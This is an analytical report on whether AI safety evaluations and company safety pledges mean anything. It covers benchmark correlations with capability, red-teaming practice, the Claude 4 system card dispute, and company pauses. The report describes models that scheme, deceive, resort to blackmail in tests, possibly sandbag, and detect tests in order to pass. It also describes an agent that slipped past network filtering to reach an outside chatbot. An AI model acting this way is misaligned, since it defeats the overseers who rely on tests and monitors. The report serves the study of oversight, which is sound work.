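Spending more on evaluations does little for safety if the tests measure the wrong thing. Critics who call evaluation a checkbox exercise say that developers run a standard set of tests, publish the scores and release the model, even though the scores are little guide to the harm the model could do. Researchers can check part of this charge by comparing the scores of many models. The rest depends on how a company uses its tests, which is harder for outsiders to see.

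### Safety scores that rise with capability

To find out which safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If w₁ is the weight on the first benchmark, and so on, the capabilities score of model i is

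scoreᵢ = Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢ₁₂w₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with the capabilities score is hard to tell apart from a capability test. The researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

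| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Fair decisions about people of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, or prompts written to get past safety training | HarmBench, with human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
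| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to models' general capability. Scores on bias and jailbreak tests mostly did not track it. On sycophancy and weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse, so general progress made those problems harder.

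The formula used to score a benchmark can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, while another answers 95% correctly and always reports 85% confidence. The weaker model is perfectly calibrated, and the stronger one is off by 10 percentage points. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, favors the stronger model, at about 0.06 to 0.24, because it also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

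A high correlation means that a developer should not present the improvement as separate progress on safety. The property can still be important, since a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. A benchmark that scored models by flipping coins would have a correlation near zero. The one-half figure also depends on which benchmarks they picked, and the models they tested are now more than two years old.

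### What later studies found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. After dropping eight benchmarks that no longer separated the models or had formatting problems, they checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing ranked models in the same order. Capability benchmarks usually did, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A company could therefore change which of its models looks least biased by switching bias tests.

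Whether two benchmarks agreed sometimes depended more on how they scored answers than on their subject. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks that use another language model as the judge from all the others, sharing a scoring format strongly predicted agreement (coefficient 0.53), but sharing a subject did not (−0.06).

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a strong correlation with capability (0.77) only for the BBQ questions that the passage does answer. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias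 result that companies report for new commercial models, so buyers may learn more about a model's reasoning than about its fairness.

These results broadly support the 2024 finding, and they held for models released before and after October 2024. However, weak agreement between two safety benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. Bias takes many forms, and a model could treat men and women alike while treating old and young people differently. Some benchmarks also worked as intended. OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, did not behave like a test of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

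Tests of AI agents have further problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its score is

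F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Another of the four, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came out safest of 18 on AgentHarm but recognized only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge as harmless, the worst result. Wang and colleagues accept such disagreement because the benchmarks test different behavior, but they consider it a mistake to use one score as a general measure of an agent's safety.

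Some evidence also supports the benchmarks. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, so both probably measure willingness to help with harmful requests. Correlations from small samples can be misleading, though. Among the first seven models tested, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with recognizing harmless records, which suggested a trade-off, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

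*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how prone models are to take dangerous actions when working as agents. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had recommended that designers look for safety measures like this one, which don't simply rise with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most prone to dangerous actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was capable and much less prone to them.

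These studies can support the charge against many popular benchmarks by showing that those tests mostly measure something other than safety. But none of the studies compared benchmark scores with harm from models in use, so they can't show that the remaining benchmarks predict accidents or misuse.

### What red-teaming covers

Red-teaming doesn't have to rely on a fixed list of questions, so it can find failures that no benchmark includes. It is also harder to compare between companies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red-teaming is.

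The exercises differed in several ways:

- The purpose ranged from specific risks to national security to a general search for "harmful" behavior, and the general search was more common.
- The testers were handpicked experts, members of the public or other language models. Experts often had few limits on their time, and two exercises went on for six or seven months before release. Members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task.
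- Most testers could use a model only as an outside customer would, but some experts received versions without safeguards.
- Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behavior the testers found, and none reported its full cost.

These choices affect what a team finds. Testers with little time tended to repeat attacks they knew would work and leave harder risks untested. Two exercises could therefore report the same number of successful attacks after testing for very different risks. The research papers had a similar bias. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language, while 19 dealt only with outputs that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information.

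The companies often gave few details of how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes worked. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model, though this reflects companies' decisions more than the quality of the tests. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theater.

The study's evidence doesn't support dismissing red-teaming. In every case it examined, red-teaming uncovered harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The study also relied on public reports, so the companies may have done better work in private.

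*When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater* is by a practitioner who built automated testing tools at Giskard, an AI testing company, and admits to marketing them as red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a real attack on an organization, often without telling the people who defend it. In AI, the author has too often seen people run a set of hostile prompts, collect the answers, produce a neat report and call that red-teaming. The author still thinks everyone should run such prompts as a first step, because they are cheap and catch some failures early. The harder part is studying a particular system and its users, and imagining failures that nobody has listed.

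### The dispute over Claude 4's system card

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for its new models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which looked for signs that a model had aims or habits its developers didn't want. A pseudonymous critic who had read the card doubted that such an assessment would stop a company from releasing a misaligned model.

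The main objection was to how Anthropic used its tests. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and, as the critic understood it, used the results to guide training until the model passed most of them. The released model would then pass because Anthropic had kept going until it had one that did. A dangerous model could still pass if it had learned to behave well in the situations Anthropic tested but not elsewhere, or if it knew it was in a test and behaved well in order to be released. The critic strongly doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive in this way, but hardly any of that confidence came from the system card. The critic asked whether a company that had released a deceptive model by mistake would have published much the same card.

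The critic pointed to several gaps:

- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing it. Apollo did not test the final model. Anthropic believed that a new test would have gone better.
- Opus 4 sometimes recognized that it was in a test. Anthropic measured how often this happened in only one of its evaluations, by counting the times the model brought it up. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it.
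- Opus 4 was worse than generally weaker models at hiding sabotage. It might have been doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but the card didn't raise that possibility when it discussed the result.

The critic wanted Anthropic to keep some tests out of training and run them only on the final model. The critic also asked for more outside testing, more realistic scenarios, and an explanation of what result a misaligned model would have produced on each test.

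Several Anthropic researchers replied, including two who had worked on the assessment. One of these co-authors said that the critic had mostly misdescribed the process. People and automated tools had searched for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, and the team had not trained it against a fixed set of alignment tests. The team had also recorded some bad behavior without training specifically against it. For example, they did not understand why the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, and they thought that training on near-copies of the scenario would be too narrow a fix. The co-author also cited the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, but later withdrew that example because Anthropic had tried to reduce the behavior.

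The same co-author said the assessment was not a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case could not rest mainly on Opus 4's alignment, because the model was not aligned well enough. The better argument for releasing it was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried its hardest or someone with basic technical knowledge misused it. The co-author had felt nervous while writing the assessment and wanted to give readers enough information to decide whether to be nervous too.

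The other co-author responded to the concern about deception by noting that the team had also tested earlier snapshots and similar older models. The co-author argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point in its development, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This is a good reply if a model learns to deceive gradually and clumsily, but a weaker one if it learns to recognize tests before it develops the behavior they are meant to catch.

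Both sides conceded a good deal. The critic accepted that Anthropic probably had evidence it could not fit into the card, and so trusted the company's judgment to some extent. The first co-author agreed that searching for new failures does not solve the problem, because a company can also keep training until its best testers find nothing. They wished the team had studied sandbagging more, and were unsure whether the assessment had missed important behavior. The second co-author called the assessment an incomplete pilot that could have been much more rigorous, and said the team had not saved any tests for the end.

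Another Anthropic researcher added that company policy would require a real argument for alignment once its models reached a higher level of ability in AI research. This did little to reassure one commenter, who saw no reason to expect a better procedure in time for more capable models if the current one was inadequate for relatively simple ones.

The critic seems to have been wrong about part of Anthropic's method but right about how little a reader could infer from the card. The co-authors' best evidence included informal experiments and thousands of pages of examples that the public could not see. One co-author suggested that neutral experts might someday read such material and judge whether it supports the company's conclusions.

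### How much a pass should lower the estimated risk

The value of a pass depends mainly on how often an unsafe model would also pass. Let p be the share of models that are unsafe before testing, u the chance that an unsafe model passes, and s the chance that a safe one does. The chance that a model is unsafe even though it passed is

pu / (pu + (1 − p)s)

Suppose 10% of models are unsafe and 95% of safe models pass an evaluation. If 80% of unsafe models also pass, then out of 1,000 models, 80 unsafe and 855 safe ones pass. A model that passes has an 80 in 935 chance of being unsafe, or about 8.6%, which is only slightly below the 10% before the test. If only 20% of unsafe models pass, the chance falls to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%, but a system card could report the same pass in both cases.

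Retraining after a failure changes these figures. Suppose the company uses the better test, which 20% of unsafe models pass, and retrains and retests each model until it passes. If retraining only teaches models how to pass, every unsafe model eventually passes and the risk returns to 10%. If each round of retraining has a 50% chance of making an unsafe model safe, a third of the initially unsafe models pass while still unsafe, and the risk is about 3.3%.

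A test that has guided training can therefore help a company fix its models, although the final pass adds no further information. The critic's argument is too strong if it implies that such a test is worthless. A second test that the company had not used in training could add some information. If it had the same pass rates and missed different models, a pass on it would lower the risk from 3.3% to about 0.7%. The company can use the second test this way only once, because if the model fails and the company retrains it to pass, that test has become part of training too.

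### Models that recognize tests

Extra tests help much less if an unsafe model can detect all of them. Suppose half of the unsafe models can detect when they are being tested and always behave well then. Even if the tests catch the other half, 50 unsafe models and 855 safe ones out of the original 1,000 will pass. A model that passes then has about a 5.5% chance of being unsafe, and more tests with the same weakness cannot lower it.

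Some tests are easy to recognize. In an older Anthropic experiment on manipulation, the model's instructions said it would be assessed on leading a user to the wrong answer without seeming suspicious. A participant in the dispute over the system card noted that common testing software gives an agent a special tool to submit its work, and that capable models treat the tool as a clue that they are being tested. The critic recommended realistic conversations, believable characters, and simulated computers full of irrelevant files, as real ones are. A co-author strongly agreed and called realism one of the biggest concerns about most existing public tests.

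The problem remained in 2026, when Jacob Coxon raised it after leaving Anthropic. Efforts to make test scenarios more realistic may not keep up with models' ability to spot artificial ones. Language models learn by working out what kind of text they are reading and what is likely to come next, so this ability should improve along with their others.

A model that recognizes a test may look safer than it is, but it may also look more dangerous. For example, it might treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and play the villain. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the model behaves differently when it takes the situation to be real, not just how often it mentions a test. They can start by running the same task in more and less realistic versions.

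### What a test can establish

A successful demonstration is the most reliable result an evaluation can produce. If a model breaks into a test computer, it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on capability. A failure is weaker evidence, since a better method might have drawn out the ability. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.

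Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. This matters for Opus 4 because the co-author's argument for releasing it depended on what the model could not do. Evaluators can strengthen such an argument by training the model on the dangerous task and checking whether it still fails. This makes sandbagging harder, but it works only for tasks people know how to teach, which excludes attacks no human has thought of.

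Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about evaluations of misuse by people. Evaluators may be better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, for instance if only they have a version without safeguards. In that case, their failure to do harm with the model is useful evidence that attackers would fail too. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the company publishes its files. It also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, because the model may be able to use abilities the evaluators never found.

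Some companies test for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and treat them as warning signs. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough. If a model gains both between one round of tests and the next, the warning comes too late.

Tests of how a model tends to behave have a similar limit. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behavior is below roughly 3/n. A thousand clean trials put the rate below 0.3%, which would still allow 3 million failures in a billion uses. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitor blocked one in 47,000 actions by the company's agents. If bad actions are that rare, a random sample of 1,000 actions has only about a 2% chance of including one.

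The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Red-teamers can find failures more effectively than random sampling because they look for the situations in which a model is most likely to fail. But their results can't be converted into a failure rate, since nobody knows how often those situations come up in practice.

These limits are a reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety. A pass is reassuring only to someone who knows how often the evaluation misses dangerous abilities. But the limits do not make evaluation performative, because a company that finds a dangerous ability has learned something definite and can act on it.

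### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers who work on nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons have an older idea of what it takes to show that something is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper from the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. Their main concern is military use, but much of the argument applies more widely.

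In safety engineering, people first decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through a democratic process, and engineers then show that a specific system in a specific setting stays within that limit. Some industries express the limit as a safety integrity level. At the strictest level, a protective system may fail no more than 0.01% of the times it is needed. Engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a single failure to demonstrate this with 95% confidence by testing alone. AI developers, by contrast, make claims in their safety frameworks such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without stating an acceptable probability or defining catastrophe.

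Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing a model's safety without reference to a specific use. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and they have no standard test for all vehicles. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles or general knowledge can't show that the model is fit to choose military targets. They say red-teaming has the same flaw, because testers look for harmful outputs without specifying where the model will operate or what would count as harm there.

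This is a strong argument against treating a benchmark score as approval for a particular use. A hospital that buys a chatbot needs to know how often it gives dangerous advice to that hospital's patients, and no general benchmark can measure that. The studies by Desai and Wang and their colleagues support the same conclusion, since a model that ranks well on one safety test can rank badly on another.

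The engineering approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models because a developer can't write a safety case for every use that customers will think of. Nuclear engineers can also estimate the chance of an accident from decades of component failures, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that act on their own. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many claims about the dangers of such systems as speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the Hugging Face break-in. Tests for dangerous abilities address a risk that a safety case for one hospital's chatbot would probably leave out.

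The two approaches can be combined, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety methods could improve capability evaluations. A developer could test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and each organization that uses the model for something important could test the complete system against a stated limit. The Claude 4 assessment covered part of the developer's testing, and its co-authors agreed that it fell short of a safety case.

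## Whether safety findings change company decisions

Even a sound evaluation prevents nothing until someone acts on the result. Since April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several delays and restrictions and given safety as the reason. Both have also loosened the rules that were supposed to produce such delays. Three questions help in judging each case:

- Was there a safety finding, such as a test result or an incident? Without one, the company may have had some other reason to wait.
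- Had the company written down beforehand what it would do? If not, it could choose whatever response suited it at the time.
- Did the company act against its commercial interest? If the safe choice was also the profitable one, the case reveals little about what the company would do when the two conflict.

A case that meets all three criteria is good evidence that safety work can change a decision, but not that the decision prevented harm.

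| Case | Safety finding | Rule written beforehand | Against commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | None on hacking in its February policy | Partly |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, but loosely worded | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Yes | Only for the run that misbehaved | Probably |
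| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but xAI did not apply it | No |
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals, April 2025 | No | OpenAI loosened the rule | No |
| Anthropic revises its safety framework, February 2026 | No | Anthropic loosened the rule | No |

### Restraint that companies chose

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations to use in securing their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

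Anthropic seems to have had no rule requiring the restriction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. The company gave up two months of general sales before launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on June 9. But the restriction also showed potential customers how capable the model was, which is why critics call such warnings advertising.

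OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. The pause had two causes. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI began its security response on July 5, a day after an internal service that the models had misused became unstable and stopped. The second was that OpenAI judged on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety framework.

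OpenAI already had a rule for Critical models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI paused many Astra jobs but let others continue under stricter security, and its account of the pause does not mention the halt rule. The rule is also weaker than it sounds, because the halt ends once OpenAI specifies the safeguards, and OpenAI decides what they are. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and customers were using the model by September 11.

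OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. The pause may have cost less than it appears, because a company short of chips may be able to use those freed by pausing training to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

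The September pause is a better test because OpenAI had written a relevant rule a month before. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the rule required staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. On September 20, an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the August rule covered this alert, OpenAI stopped the job about two hours late.

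OpenAI then went further than the rule required. In IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explains that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Because that assumption had failed, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested the system. The pause ended on October 1.

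In November, OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Software now stops a job if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also use a central control to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher didn't write a stop function into the program. These controls make a two-hour delay less likely.

On September 28 OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, when not having a new model would be awkward, but also a day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety. Unless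 OpenAI says what the bar was and when it set it, outsiders can't tell whether the company followed a rule or made a judgment on the day.

Several of these findings came from models that misbehaved during use or training, and scheduled tests had missed some of the behavior. In July, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had not caught (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). If this pattern is typical, monitoring may give companies more findings that they act on than another benchmark would.

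Public cases also give a lopsided picture because a company has more reason to announce a delay than to announce that it released a model despite a bad result. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI says it documents the group's decisions. A yearly count of how often leaders overruled the group would show more about whether safety findings change decisions than any single delay.

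### Steps that a government required

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) covers both cases.

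The withdrawal is evidence of what a government can do, but not of what Anthropic would have done alone. The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify because a company can refuse a request. But a company that knows officials can use export controls has good reason to agree, so the limited release is weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

### Rules that companies ignored or read narrowly

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the plainest case of a finding that changed nothing. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a rule it published in August 2025, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that the model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control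 is arguably greater with models that act as agents.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. The company's framework requires such a model to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, but OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the requirement applied in this case. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. The framework mentions that ability when describing the risk, but the requirement doesn't include it as a condition, so the critics' reading fits the text better. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

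Outsiders could not tell whether Google had a safety finding at all. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said it had carried out additional ones.

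Gallagher works with the Midas Project, which looks for such violations, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often companies follow their rules. But they show that a company may not follow a rule it has published, even one that includes a specific number.

### Rules that companies rewrote

Anthropic's safety policy used to contain a stronger promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version included a promise to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic split the policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

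Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests could not establish that the danger was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report's assessment that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would betray the policy's intent.

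The policy also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is true only if the pause increases the other companies' risk by more than the risk it removes. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 4. A pause removes Anthropic's 1 point, so it makes the world less safe only if the rivals' share then rises above 5. Anthropic's presence at the frontier would therefore have to be cutting its rivals' risk by more than a fifth. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect, and it has a commercial reason to believe the effect is large.

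Some commitments to delay remain, and they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
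| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and some have weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation Anthropic considers likely. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report containing that justification. This is a real check, but both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

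Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the policy's threshold. A rule written beforehand therefore changed what Anthropic released, at a cost the company considered reasonable.

The best argument for the revision comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Gallagher quotes him as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But when a test is ambiguous and a bad result would be ruinous, a strict rule gives the company a reason not to find dangerous capabilities. Loosening the rule reduces that pressure but also removes the consequence that made the finding matter. Another remedy would be to let someone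 outside the company decide what the test shows.

OpenAI's 2025 clause is narrower. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

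These conditions are better than an unconditional exception, and the public notice would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the exception. But the clause still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and it can more easily call its own contribution to the risk small once a rival has raised the danger.

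Neither revision followed a finding that the old safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It changed the rule before the rule could force an expensive pause, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its promise. It has also kept changing the policy, issuing four more versions by July 8, for a total of five in less than five months.

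### The AI Safety Index

Outside reviewers have tried to grade these commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, had seven experts assess nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025.

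The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Reviewers called this "moving goalpost". Readers can check much of this finding against the companies' published frameworks, which support it more strongly for Anthropic, which gave up a general commitment, than for OpenAI, which added a conditional exception.

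The grades should be treated with more caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that they rest largely on public policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. The four that didn't respond also have the four lowest scores. They may be the least careful companies, or they may have lost marks for not responding, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. A company that writes good policies and ignores them could score well on such an index.

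The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. Another panel might have given less weight to existential safety, in which no company scored above a D+. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open-weight models like its own, because the businesses that use them decide which safety controls to add. The objection is fair for controls that only a company hosting its own models could apply. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, and a developer that can't recall a model has more reason to test it before release.

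The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its grades don't cover OpenAI's pauses in August and September. The pauses also don't refute the finding about pledges, because a company can weaken a promise one year and still show restraint the next. Outsiders then depend on the company's judgment at the time rather than on its promise.

### Days instead of weeks

A company can't act on a problem that testers had no time to find. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Many had to share one connection with a cap on its use, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had. Axios doesn't say how many testers reported this or which companies they meant, so the practice may not be universal.

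Shortening a test makes it harder to rule out rare failures. A tester who runs 200 trials a day can complete 2,800 in two weeks. If none shows a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Three days allow 600 trials, and if none shows a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.5%. A company could truthfully report in both cases that outside testers had found no problem.

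Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who complains about getting only three days may get no access next time. METR has since obtained permanent access at Anthropic, which eases the shortage of time there, but Anthropic still grants that access by choice.

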